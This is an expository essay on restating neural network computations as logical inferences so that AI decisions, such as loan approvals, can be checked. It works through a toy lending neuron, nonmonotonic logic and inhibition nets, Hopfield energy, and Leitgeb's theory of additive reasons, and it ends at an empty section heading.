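# Reconstructing neural network inferences in logic to make AI decisions transparent and checkable

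## What does it mean to reconstruct a network's inference?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as a label or a score. It does this through arithmetic on numbers learned from examples, and nothing in that arithmetic has the form of a premise or a rule. Reconstructing a network's inference means restating what the network computes as steps from premises to a conclusion, in a formal language with defined meaning. The tools for this come from logic, probability theory and the philosophical theory of reasons. If the reconstruction succeeds, an outsider can check whether a decision follows from acceptable premises by acceptable steps. A decision given to outsiders in this checkable form is called rationally verifiable.

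The phrase comes from Hannes Leitgeb, chair of logic and philosophy of language at LMU Munich, who set out the programme in a January 2026 interview, LMU's *In the philosophy lab*. He expects logic to return to computer science as "a tool for reconstructing and critically evaluating" the ways in which networks draw conclusions. Networks would still learn from examples, and researchers would use logic to examine what the networks had learned. He does not believe in a return to symbolic AI, in which engineers wrote the symbols and rules by hand. He wants logic to play this role because networks now make loan decisions and risk analyses, and people must be able to tell whether those are justified. He has worked on the question since his dissertation around 2000, which gave a positive answer that he now describes as "mere proofs of existence". He says that if researchers combine theories of reasons,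 logical methods and machine learning cleverly, they could build systems that are both powerful and rationally verifiable.

### From inputs to a score

A made-up lender decides on loans with a single neuron, the basic unit of a network, so the arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand. The neuron takes four inputs, each 1 for yes or 0 for no. It multiplies each input by a fixed number, called its weight, then adds up the products and subtracts 2.5 to get a score. If the score is above 0, the lender approves the loan. Two of the applicants are Anna and Ben.

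| Input | Weight | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Low debt | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No past default | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives in district D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score, after subtracting 2.5 | | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Anna and Ben both get their loans, although both have defaulted before and Ben also has high debt. Four yes-or-no inputs allow 16 possible applicants, and the lender approves 8 of them. Seven have a steady income and at least one of the other three points in their favour, and the eighth has all three but no steady income.

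Networks in real use have many neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron passes on a number called its activation. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer produces the output. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and changes the weights slightly to reduce it.

The lender's weights can be read as reasons, with income counting double and the rest counting once, only because someone labelled the inputs and a single step separates them from the decision. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a case with neither feature. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and the bank turns her down because a network named SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550 out of 1000. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 neurons and some 150,000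 weighted connections, and tells her that it was trained on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor. It also lets her watch her own file, a list of about 100,000 integers, run through the layers until 550 comes out. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle whose output begins with the number 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her. The bank replies that a single neuron's output has no meaning by itself. Lucie still doesn't know whether the reason was her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can find each of these in the input list, but it cannot tell her how SmartCredit used them.

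The bank has disclosed everything, and more numbers would not help. A weight fixes how one number depends on another for every applicant. It is neither true nor false, so nobody can dispute it or use it to support a conclusion. The training history explains why SmartCredit has these weights rather than others, but Lucie asked about herself. She wants a claim about her case that she could recognise as a ground for the refusal and perhaps contest.

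### Worlds, propositions and degrees of belief

Logic starts from claims. Five notions are enough to begin with, and the lender can illustrate all of them.

A possible world is one complete way a case could be. If only the four inputs matter, the lender has 16 worlds, one for each possible applicant. If we also want to ask whether its decisions are right, each world must include whether the applicant would repay, which doubles the number to 32. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) likewise defines each world as an image together with its correct label.

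This approach treats a proposition, or claim, as the set of worlds in which it is true. "The applicant has a steady income" is a set of eight worlds, "the lender approves" is another set of eight, and the two sets share seven worlds. On a rival view, propositions have parts, as sentences have words. The set view is easier to calculate with, but it counts two claims that are true in exactly the same worlds as one proposition.

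A conclusion follows from a premise if it is true in every world where the premise is true. Logical consequence is therefore the inclusion of one set of worlds in another. Given the lender's rule, approval follows from "steady income and low debt", since all four applicants who fit that description score at least 0.5. It does not follow from "steady income" alone, because an applicant with a steady income and nothing else scores −0.5, and one such world is enough to make the inference invalid.

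A degree of belief is a probability that a system gives to a proposition, or that others treat it as giving. In the interview, Leitgeb gives the example that someone who is 70 percent certain that the sun will shine tomorrow must be 30 percent certain that it won't. A believer divides a total probability of 1 among all the worlds, and the probability of a proposition is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true. Someone who knows the lender's rule but nothing about the next applicant, and who treats all 16 worlds as equally likely, has a degree of belief of 8/16 that the applicant will be approved.

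Updating means changing those degrees of belief when evidence arrives. The standard rule is conditional probability, which sets the new degree of belief in A, after learning E, to P(A and E) divided by P(E). In effect, the believer strikes out the worlds that E excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. The observer of the lender moves from 1/2 to 7/8 if she learns that the applicant has a steady income, and from 1/2 to 5/8 if she learns only that the applicant lives in district D.

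### Four aims under one word

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that AI research has still not agreed on what "explanation" or "justification" means. The literature uses these terms for at least four different aims, and achieving one does not guarantee the others.

The most modest reconstruction describes a network as if it inferred. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes describing AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as what they treat as true, with what probability, and what they aim at. Chalmers includes even a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, and he calls such attitudes "generalized" to avoid arguing about whether thermostats have minds. The description may draw on behaviour alone or on internal mechanisms as well. Chalmers links the project to a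 philosophical exercise of the 1970s, in which Donald Davidson asked how one could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from behaviour, and David Lewis asked how one could do so from all the physical facts about the stranger. Lewis's thought experiment is closer to a real task for AI, because researchers can have near-full knowledge of the computation. They still have to work out the attitudes from the computation, and in January 2025 Chalmers saw no broad and reliable technique for that. His long-term goal is a log of a system's attitudes over time, ideally with "reason logging", which links earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped to form.

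A description can match a network's outputs and still be wrong about what causes them. Suppose a second lender has no weights and looks up each applicant in a 16-row table, filled in to match the first lender's decisions. "It approves anyone with an income and one other good point, and anyone with all three of the others" describes both lenders' decisions exactly, but "It counts income double" describes only the first lender's mechanism. Fidelity is how often a reconstruction gives the same output as the network, while faithfulness is whether it describes what produces that output inside the network. Hornischer and Leitgeb distinguish such relations using a triangle whose corners are the network, its interpretation and the world. Accuracy relates the network to the world, faithfulness relates the interpretation to the network, and what they call correctness requires that the structure the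 interpretation finds in the network match the structure of the world.

An explanation can be completely faithful to what a network computes and still reveal bad reasoning. Judging the inference requires a norm, such as a law of logic or probability, or a standard of sound lending. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that a justification explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily aim to explain how the system reached it. Mueller, Hoffman, Clancey and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, trace this distinction in AI back to XPLAIN, a 1983 program that justified its recommendations from background knowledge, and they warn that a justification can also deceive. Their example is the assurance that a medical system is based on input from the best physicians in the country, which may persuade people to rely on the system without telling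 them anything about its limits.

Computer scientists can prove statements about ordinary programs, such as "if the input is 1, the output is even", an example from Hornischer's *Semantics for Non-symbolic Computation*. The proof covers every run that starts from 1 and finishes. Hornischer wants to prove similar statements about networks, including networks in training, such as that whenever we observe one property now, we will observe another at the next step. Such proofs are easy for the toy lender. It gives a loan to every applicant with a steady income and an address in district D, whatever their debts and defaults, because 2 + 1 − 2.5 is above 0. We can prove that the lender follows this policy even though a loan officer might well be appalled by it.

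Leitgeb's "reconstructing and critically evaluating" therefore depends on the causal claim that the network actually made the reconstructed inference. If it didn't, the critic has evaluated something else.

### What moved the decision and what justifies it

Philosophers have long drawn a related distinction between the reasons that justify a person's action and the reasons that motivate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, by Maria Alvarez, gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative, or justifying, reason for it. But if the government acts because certain ministers hold shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks, those shares are its motivating reason. The two kinds of reason can coincide. *Epistemic Reasons I* makes the same distinction for beliefs and other attitudes, which matters here because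 a credit score resembles a belief about repayment at least as much as it resembles an action.

Ben's loan shows the same distinction. Without his address in district D, his score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so the address made the difference. Whether it justifies the loan depends on facts outside the lending network. The address is evidence that Ben will repay only if people in district D repay better than others. Even then, whether a lender may use it is a separate question, as is what the law entitles Ben to be told about it.

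A second example from the encyclopedia separates what moves an agent from what explains the act. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. The supposed infidelity moves him, the fact that he believes in it explains the killing, and nothing justifies it. Suppose Ben's payslip is a forgery and he has no steady income. The 1 in the first input slot still explains the approval, but the income that counted in favor of the loan, if we read the lender as a reasoner, does not exist. Philosophers disagree about whether such a decision is justified. In a similar case, a man orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol that looks just like one. Objectivists hold that he has no reason to drink it, since only the facts count, while perspectivists hold that he has one, given what he reasonably believes. For rational verifiability, this means that checking the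 steps and checking the premises are separate jobs, because the lender's step from the file to the approval can be correct even when the file is false.

In *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons*, Leitgeb gives axioms for normative, or justifying, reasons for belief, which he takes to be facts that support a belief with a certain numerical strength. The method that he and Hornischer derive from this theory assigns such strengths to neurons, but a neuron's activation is primarily a cause. A large strength may therefore show only that the neuron is active when the network reaches a conclusion, or pushes the network towards it, even if little else supports that conclusion.

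A good record may not be enough reason to trust a network without reconstructing its inferences. Cappelen and Dever consider treating a stop sign detector's output as evidence without attributing any meaning to it. They worry that training shows only that the detector responds to some property that most of the positive examples had and most of the negative ones lacked. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make such systems fail, which suggests that the property was never quite that of being a stop sign. Similarly, a lending network that rewards an address could have a good record only until the district's fortunes changed.

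Cappelen and Dever are just as sceptical of looking for reasons inside the network. People have always explained and justified their decisions without knowing how their brains are wired, so giving reasons doesn't require such knowledge. Cappelen and Dever are tempted to call it irrelevant as well, in which case research on the internal structure of networks will never arrive at reasons. They think a system's states get their meaning from outside the system, through its history and use. The premise about people is right, and the argument has force for justifying reasons, since a loan officer can defend a refusal without a brain scan. It is much weaker for moving reasons. The ministers with shares can recite the case about child obesity as well as anyone, and it takes evidence of what influenced the decision to expose them. Such evidence is patchy for a human government, but a network's computation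 can be recorded completely, down to the last activation. That record consists of numbers, though, and before anyone can read a reason out of it, someone has to show that the passage from one state of a network to the next can count as a step of inference.

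## Can a network's changes of state be read as logical inferences?

Logic and neural networks have been linked since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of the neuron in 1943. Günther (2014), in *Logical Symbolicism vs. Dynamicist Connectionism*, credits them with the first proof that a logic and a class of networks match. Their model assumed that a neuron either fires or stays silent, that the only delay is in passing signals between neurons, and that the wiring never changes. Such a neuron computes a truth function because whether it fires depends only on which of its inputs fire, just as the truth of "A and B" depends only on the truth of A and of B. With two inputs of weight 1, a neuron that needs a total of 2 to fire computes "and", and one that needs a total of 1 computes "or".

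McCulloch and Pitts could therefore describe any network of this kind in time-stamped formulas, such as "neuron 3 fires at time 5 if and only if neurons 1 and 2 fire at time 4". They also proved the converse, that logical derivations in such formulas have matching networks. The toy lender is one of these neurons, and its approval rule is its truth function.

For a trained network like SmartCredit, this translation gives formulas about neurons, but Lucie wanted to hear about her income. Learned networks often use distributed representation, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons and one neuron takes part in many patterns. A true formula about neuron 3 therefore has no obvious meaning outside the network.

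Classical logic is also a poor fit if we read the active inputs as premises and the activity they lead to as the conclusion. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more, but in a network, a negative weight allows one extra active input to switch an output off. Following earlier work by logicians, Günther therefore treats the network's computation as a kind of inference in which new premises can cancel old conclusions.

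### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

Someone who hears that an animal is a bird will conclude that it flies, and will withdraw the conclusion on learning that it is a penguin. Logicians call such inference nonmonotonic. It relies on defaults, rules of the form "if A, then normally B" that allow exceptions. Defaults still have a logic, and Leitgeb's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* uses the version that Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor worked out in 1990. These are the main rules of that logic, with made-up examples.

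| Rule | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | If A, then normally A. | Nurses are normally nurses. |
| Cut | From "if A, normally B" and "if A and B, normally C", infer "if A, normally C". | Nurses normally have a steady income, and nurses with a steady income normally repay. So nurses normally repay. |
| Cautious monotonicity | From "if A, normally B" and "if A, normally C", infer "if A and B, normally C". | Nurses normally have a steady income, and they normally repay. So nurses with a steady income normally repay. |
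| And | From "if A, normally B" and "if A, normally C", infer "if A, normally B and C". | Nurses normally have a steady income, and they normally repay. So nurses normally do both. |
| Or | From "if A, normally C" and "if B, normally C", infer "if A or B, normally C". | Nurses normally repay, and so do teachers. So people who are nurses or teachers normally repay. |

Cautious monotonicity lets us add only premises that we would have inferred anyway, whereas classical logic lets us add any premise. Nurses don't normally go bankrupt, so the rule leaves open whether bankrupt nurses repay.

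The weakest system Leitgeb considers, C, consists of reflexivity, cut, cautious monotonicity, and two rules that let us replace a premise with a logically equivalent one and weaken a conclusion to anything it entails. The rule And follows from these, although it is hard to accept for someone who believes a default only because exceptions are rare.

Adding a rule called Loop gives the system CL. If nurses are normally tenants, tenants are normally city dwellers and city dwellers are normally nurses, then by Loop members of each group normally belong to the other two. Adding the rule Or as well gives the system P.

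### A net that settles on a conclusion

Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991), in *Nonmonotonic Inferences in Neural Networks*, described neural networks in general terms that covered many of the types then in use. They held the input fixed, let the network run until its activity stopped changing, and treated the stable state as the network's inference from the input. According to Günther, they studied very simple networks in which each basic proposition corresponds to a single node.

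Leitgeb kept this idea of inference and applied it to inhibition nets, which are simpler than ordinary neural networks because their links have no weights. Each node is on or off. Some links run from one node to another and excite the second node, while others run from a node to an exciting link and block that link. A node is on at the next step if the input holds it on, or if an active node excites it through a link that no active node blocks. A bias node is always on, but it does nothing in the examples below.

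A net might have three nodes labelled "penguin", "bird" and "flies". "Penguin" excites "bird", which excites "flies", but "penguin" also blocks the link from "bird" to "flies".

If the input is "bird", then "flies" comes on at the next step and nothing changes afterwards. If the input is "penguin", then "bird" comes on at the next step, but "flies" stays off because "penguin" is blocking the link. The result doesn't depend on the net's starting state. For example, if "bird" is still on from an earlier run when the input changes to "penguin", "flies" comes on for one step because the block was not yet in place, then goes off and stays off.

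So the premise "bird" leads to the conclusion "flies", but no longer does when the premise "penguin" is added. This small net never derives the conclusion that penguins cannot fly. Its "flies" node is merely inactive, as it would also be if the net contained no information about flying.

Leitgeb assigns each proposition a set of nodes rather than a single node, and he counts the net as believing the proposition when all the nodes in its set are on. The set for "A and B" contains every node in the set for A and every node in the set for B, so a more specific claim has a larger set. His bird example has four nodes. Node 1 excites nodes 2 and 3, and node 4 blocks the link from 1 to 2. The set for "bird" is node 1 alone, "flies" is nodes 1 and 2, "has wings" is nodes 1 and 3, and "penguin" is nodes 1 and 4. The set for a negated claim contains all the nodes outside the original set, so "does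 not fly" is nodes 3 and 4.

With "bird" as input, the network settles with nodes 1, 2 and 3 on, and the conclusion is that the animal flies and has wings. With "penguin" as input, it settles with nodes 1, 3 and 4 on. This state contains the patterns for "has wings" and "does not fly", so the conclusion is that the animal has wings but does not fly.

We can make sense of these patterns by connecting them with possible worlds. In the proofs of his main theorems, Leitgeb has each node stand for a situation, and he includes the node in a claim's pattern exactly when the claim is false in that situation. If we read the four nodes this way, each one rules out one world when it comes on.

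| Node | World that it rules out | Input "bird" | Input "penguin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not a bird or a penguin, no wings, does not fly | Out | Out |
| 2 | A penguin with wings that does not fly | Out | Remains |
| 3 | A penguin without wings that flies | Out | Out |
| 4 | A bird with wings that flies and is not a penguin | Remains | Out |

The input "bird" rules out only the world with no bird. As the network settles into a stable state, it also rules out the two penguin worlds, leaving an ordinary bird. With the input "penguin", settling rules out the wingless penguin and leaves an ordinary one. Conditional probability rules out only the worlds that the evidence excludes, while the network also rules out others as abnormal. Its conclusions can therefore go beyond the premises, and a new premise can overturn them.

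### What Leitgeb's theorems prove

If each input leads a network to only one stable state, the network's inferences resemble good reasoning in two ways. Suppose the input "bird" leads to a stable state in which "flies" is on. If we then hold "flies" on as a second input, that state is still stable, because "flies" was already on. Since there is only one stable state for each input, the network must settle there again. Adding an inferred conclusion to the premises therefore creates no new conclusions (cut) and removes no old ones (cautious monotonicity).

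Leitgeb's theorems match five systems of rules with five classes of finite nets. In each case, a consistent set of defaults obeys the system's rules if and only if some net in the class, with a suitable assignment of patterns to propositions, has exactly those defaults.

| System of rules | Nets |
|---|---|
| C | Cycles allowed, provided that every input that expresses a proposition leads to one stable state from any starting point |
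| CL: C plus Loop | No cycles |
| P: CL plus Or | No cycles; the pattern for "A or B" is the overlap of the patterns for A and B; the pattern for "not A" is the rest of the meaningful nodes; switching on more meaningful nodes can never switch on another one |
| CM: C plus full monotonicity | As for C, but with no blocking links |
| M: C plus contraposition (from "if A, normally B" to "if not B, normally not A") | As for P, but with no blocking links |

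Any net in the class satisfies the system, given a suitable assignment of patterns. Conversely, Leitgeb constructs a net for any consistent set of defaults. For P, he uses Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor's result that an ordering of situations from more to less normal can represent any such set. A default "if A, normally B" is true in this ordering if B holds in all the most normal situations where A holds. Leitgeb gives every situation a node. The bias node switches on the node of each situation that has more normal ones below it, unless the nodes of all those more normal situations are on, in which case a blocking link prevents this. When the net settles on input A, the silent nodes are exactly those of the most normal situations where A is true.

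The construction requires someone to write down the defaults first. A net with one node for every world can also double in size with each new proposition. The conditions on "or" and "not" in the row for P are less natural than they look, and Leitgeb admits that he introduced them mainly to make the theorem work.

Leitgeb treats the wiring of these nets as fixed, so nothing in them is learned, though he mentions learned defaults as a natural extension. His results still apply indirectly to some trained networks, because he has shown that a network whose neurons have binary outputs behaves like an inhibition net once its weights are fixed. But the theorems don't provide a way to find the patterns, so the analyst has to assign them, and for a trained network nobody knows beforehand whether a useful assignment will meet the conditions. Leitgeb later described his early results as mere proofs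 of existence, and that description fits these theorems well. They show that networks can reason by the rules, but not whether SmartCredit does.

Even with a good assignment, the defaults may be hard to locate. A programmer can write the bird example as a single rule, "it flies if it is a bird and we have no reason to believe it is a penguin", in which every symbol has a meaning. In an inhibition net, whole patterns of activity carry the meaning, and Leitgeb warns that we generally can't read any content into a single connection. A default depends on the wiring of the entire net. For the same reason, Günther notes that adding one default to the network may mean changing all of its wiring, even though adding it to the matching list of defaults is easy.

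Günther draws a much stronger conclusion from Leitgeb's work, which by 2005 also covered dynamical systems in general. He writes that every such system has a complete and precise description in nonmonotonic logic. But the theorem he relies on applies to interpreted systems, where propositions are already assigned to states and the states are already ordered by how much information they contain. Günther says it is an open question whether the states of actual neural networks have such an ordering. I think that question matters more for checking a decision than the equivalence does, because an outsider has to start from the network as it is.

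### Reading defaults off the weights

For some networks the defaults can be read directly off the numbers. A Hopfield network is one in which every connection has the same weight in both directions. Blutner, in *Nonmonotonic Inferences and Neural Networks*, gives each node an activation between −1 and 1, where 1 means that a proposition is true, −1 that it is false and 0 that the state leaves it open. Each state has an energy. To calculate it, multiply the activations of each pair of nodes by each other and by the weight between them, add up the results and reverse the sign:

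E(s) = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ, with each pair counted once.

Updating never raises the energy, so the network moves towards states with low energy. Blutner therefore defines a conclusion as following from a premise if it holds in all the lowest-energy states that agree with the premise. He proves that this relation obeys reflexivity, cut and cautious monotonicity.

His example has three nodes, with a weight of 0.2 between nodes 1 and 2, 0.1 between nodes 1 and 3, and −1 between nodes 2 and 3. Each weight turns into a default about two propositions:

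- p1 is true if and only if p2 is true, with strength 0.2.
- p1 is true if and only if p3 is true, with strength 0.1.
- p2 is true if and only if p3 is false, with strength 1.

If p1 is true, no state can satisfy all three defaults. The best option is to give up the weakest one, which makes p2 true and p3 false. The strengths of the defaults kept, minus the strength of the one given up, add up to 0.2 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.1, and the energy of that state is −1.1. If we add the premise that p3 is true, the best option is to give up the default with strength 0.2 instead, which lowers the total to 0.9 and reverses the conclusion about p2, making it false. Blutner proves that this match between energy and defaults holds for any weights, as long as premises and conclusions are combinations of basic propositions and their negations.

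*Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks* (Pinkas, 1991) had already shown a similar result using "penalty logic", which assigns a penalty for violating each assumption. The logic can describe every symmetric network, and every sentence of the logic has a matching network.

Blutner's result holds for any weights, so it also applies to a Hopfield network that has learned its weights. The defaults then come from the network and nobody has to write them down, which is an improvement over a hand-built net. The analyst still has to supply the propositions, one for each node. An ordinary Hopfield network can also get stuck in a state that has lower energy than its neighbours but not the lowest of all, and then its output isn't the conclusion that follows in the logic. To find the lowest-energy state, Blutner relies on a variant with random noise, the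 Boltzmann machine. He set the weights by hand in his main application, a model of English vowels in which the input "vowel" leads to the *a* sound and the input "high vowel" leads to the *u* sound. He also had to impose two strict constraints on the vowels from outside, because they did not fit into the network.

Most networks in use today do not have symmetric connections. In a multilayer perceptron, the standard layered network, signals run only forwards, from input to output. In *Weighted Defeasible Knowledge Bases and a Multipreference Semantics for a Deep Neural Network Model*, Laura Giordano and Daniele Theseider Dupré (2021) read a trained network of this kind as a set of weighted defaults. Each neuron becomes a concept, and its activation on an input is the degree to which that input falls under the concept. Each connection becomes a default that runs backwards, from a neuron to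 one of its inputs. For the toy lender, the four defaults are that approved applicants normally have a steady income (weight 2), have low debt (weight 1), have no past loan default (weight 1) and live in district D (weight 1).

An analyst can then test a default by model checking, which means going through a set of inputs and checking whether the default holds for those that activate the concept most strongly. The lender's most typical approved applicant has all four points and a score of 2.5. "Approved applicants normally live in district D" therefore passes the test, although three of the eight approved applicants live elsewhere, because "normally" refers to the network's highest scores and not to most cases. Giordano, Theseider Dupré and colleagues later tried this kind of checking on networks trained to recognise emotions in faces. The method works on trained networks and produces the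 defaults automatically, but a neuron in a hidden layer becomes a concept without a name, so someone still has to find out what it means.

*Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2021) translates the same kind of network into a graph of arguments. Each neuron is an argument that supports another if the weight between them is positive and attacks it if the weight is negative. An argument's base strength comes from the neuron's constant term, and its final strength equals the neuron's activation.

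Suppose the lender turns its score into a strength between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, a common choice in neural networks. "Approve" then starts at about 0.08 because the lender subtracts 2.5. Ben's income and address raise it to 0.62, and Anna's three points raise it to 0.82. This is easy to follow with five arguments, but SmartCredit would have more than a thousand, and Lucie would be no better off than she was with the bank's diagram. The translation is exact for trained networks because it keeps every number, so it is also no simpler than the network itself.

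### What counts as an encoding?

Networks can be matched to logics in so many ways that it is hard to tell whether two researchers mean the same thing when they say that a network "encodes" some knowledge. *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) proposes a general definition. It maps each state of the network to a set of possible worlds, then takes either the union or the intersection of the sets for the states that the network keeps returning to in the long run. The network is a "neural model" of a body of knowledge if the resulting set is not empty and the knowledge is true in every world in it. It is also a "semantic encoding" if the only claims true in all those worlds are the ones that follow from the knowledge.

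Unlike Leitgeb's nets, the network doesn't have to settle. In one of Odense and d'Avila Garcez's examples, two neurons, A and B, end up switching on and off together forever. Pooling the two states gives the worlds where A and B are both true and those where both are false, so the network encodes "A if and only if B". They compare this to the Necker cube, a drawing that people see alternately as pointing towards them and away from them.

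The definition covers many existing methods, most of which build a network from knowledge already written down. It can also apply to a trained network, but only after the analyst has chosen the map. If any map is allowed, a network with a single stable state can encode any theory, because we can map that state to all the worlds where the theory is true. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore want the map to preserve some structure, though they don't specify which. The usual restriction, one neuron per basic proposition, is too strict for knowledge about an unlimited number of objects, because no finite network has enough neurons. Looser maps spread a proposition over several neurons, which again leaves open who decides what a pattern means.

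Recent work has extended such results to the architectures behind modern AI. In *From Neural Networks to Logical Theories*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2025) use modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". "Necessarily A" is true in a world if A is true in every world related to it. Logicians can combine several modal logics by fibring, in which evaluating a formula may involve moving from a world of one logic to a world of another. Networks can be combined in a similar way, with the activity in one network setting the weights of a second and the output of the second going back into the first.

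El Harzli and colleagues show that the two kinds of fibring match exactly. In their models, two worlds are related at a given layer if the rest of the network produces the same output for both. The toy lender is too simple to need fibring, but it can show what "necessarily" means here. A statement is necessarily true of a case if it is true of every case for which the network gives the same output. Every applicant with Anna's score of 1.5 has a steady income, so "necessarily, a steady income" is true of Anna. It is false of Ben, since an applicant with the other three points and no steady income also gets 0.5.

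El Harzli and colleagues use this match to derive results for several kinds of network, including transformer encoders. Transformers are the architecture behind today's language models. Encoders process a whole text at once, whereas chatbots usually rely on decoders, which produce text piece by piece. The results hold for given weights, trained or not, and El Harzli and colleagues hope that they will eventually help to interpret what networks have learned. The results identify basic propositions only in a thin sense, since each is about one yes-or-no digit of the input. They are also non-uniform, which means that the formula matching the network's output may depend on the input. Even if the bank worked out a formula for Lucie's file, it would have no guarantee that the same formula fits the next applicant.

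## Can a neuron be read as a reason with a measurable strength?

The defaults in Leitgeb's early work either hold or fail, whereas people also weigh reasons. A loan officer may think that a steady income counts heavily in favour of a loan and that a failure to repay one years ago counts slightly against it. Leitgeb's theory of epistemic reasons can express these differences in strength. In the method that he and Hornischer derived from it, an analyst runs the network on labelled examples and calculates which claims a neuron supports, and how strongly. She doesn't have to decide beforehand what the neuron means.

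### Reasons that add up

Leitgeb begins with direct reasons. A direct reason is a fact that supports a proposition with a certain strength, or counts against it if the strength is negative. Black clouds might be a direct reason of strength 1 for rain, and flapping flags one of strength 0.5 for wind. When two such reasons combine, their strengths add up and their propositions join into one, so the clouds and flags together are a direct reason of strength 1.5 for rain with wind.

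In the mathematical version, a reason is a list of numbers, one for each possible world, and combining two reasons means adding their lists. A simple reason for rain has a positive number in every world with rain, and the same number with a minus sign in every other world. To revise her beliefs, a believer multiplies the probability of each world by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of that world's number, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If all four combinations of rain and wind are equally likely at first, the clouds and flags have this effect:

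| World | Clouds | Flags | Sum | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Rain, no wind | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Wind, no rain | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Neither | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The probability of rain rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The odds of rain, which are the probability of rain divided by the probability of no rain, rise from 1 to 7.4. Leitgeb measures strength by this change in the odds:

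strength = ½ ln(new odds ÷ old odds)

For rain, the formula returns the original 1. It includes the ½ because the clouds multiply the weight of each rain world by e and divide the weight of every other world by e, which changes the odds by a factor of e².

The formula works for any claim that is neither certain nor ruled out, including claims that a reason doesn't support directly. Leitgeb calls the result a doxastic strength, meaning it depends on what the person already believes. In an example from Hornischer and Leitgeb, if someone believes that bad weather would stop tonight's party, black clouds strongly support the claim that the party is off. Doxastic strengths don't generally add up. For rain with wind, the clouds and flags together have a doxastic strength of 0.85, not 1.5, because the formula also depends on how likely the other three worlds have become.

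Leitgeb proves that only this kind of model satisfies his axioms, with one positive constant left free to set the unit of strength. Unlike conditional probability, his way of revising beliefs never rules out a world completely. He identifies it with Hartry Field's version of a rule proposed by Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey's rule handles evidence that makes a claim more likely without making it certain, and Field's version starts from the strength of that evidence.

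The logarithm of a change in odds is an old measure of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good called the weight of evidence. A reason of strength 1 has a weight of 2 on Good's scale, if we use natural logarithms. Weights of evidence add up if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. If a second witness merely repeats the first one's statement, adding the weights would count the same evidence twice. In the published version of his theory, Leitgeb adds up only direct reasons that do not overlap. The version that he and Hornischer used for neural networks omits this restriction.

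A reason can also be too weak to justify a belief. *Nair on adding up reasons* gives the example of a coin with a 60:40 bias towards heads. On almost any probabilistic measure, the bias is a reason to believe that the coin will land heads, but nobody should believe it on that basis. In Leitgeb's units, the reason's strength is about 0.2. The paper comments on *“Adding Up” Reasons*, in which Nair asks how several reasons together can settle what someone ought to do or believe. Leitgeb's theory gives degrees of belief, so a lender who has to approve or reject a loan still needs a threshold.

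### Ranks and log odds

Wolfgang Spohn had fixed the basic ideas of ranking theory by 1983, according to *A Survey of Ranking Theory*. The theory can represent outright belief, and Skovgaard-Olsen (2015) explains in *Ranking Theory and Conditional Reasoning* that it avoids the lottery paradox, a problem with defining belief by a probability threshold. Suppose that believing something means giving it a probability above 0.99. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, we would then believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one of them will win.

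Spohn instead grades disbelief in whole numbers. A claim has rank 0 if the person does not disbelieve it, and the more firmly she disbelieves it, the higher its rank. The rank of "A or B" is the lower of the ranks of A and B. She believes A if "not A" has a rank above 0. Subtracting the rank of A from the rank of "not A" gives the two-sided rank of A, which is positive if she believes A and negative if she disbelieves it. A is a reason for C if the two-sided rank of C is higher given A than given "not A".

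Skovgaard-Olsen points out that two-sided ranks resemble the log odds in logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The toy lender is a model of this kind if we read its score as the logarithm of the odds that the applicant will repay. The parallel with ranks is only approximate, partly because probabilities follow a different rule for "or". Even so, it lets us apply Spohn's four kinds of reason to the lender, holding the rest of each file fixed:

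| Kind of reason | Two-sided rank of the conclusion | Example, with the lender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Supererogatory | Positive with or without the reason | Anna's low debt: 1.5 with it, 0.5 without |
| Sufficient | Positive with it, not positive without it | Ben's address: 0.5 with it, −0.5 without |
| Necessary | Not negative with it, negative without it | Ben's address again |
| Insufficient | Negative either way, but less so with it | Low debt and nothing else: −1.5 with it, −2.5 without |

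Low debt and an address in district D each have a weight of 1 in all these files. The rest of the file determines whether that weight is superfluous, decisive or useless, and a single number for the strength of a reason doesn't show this.

### From activations to strengths

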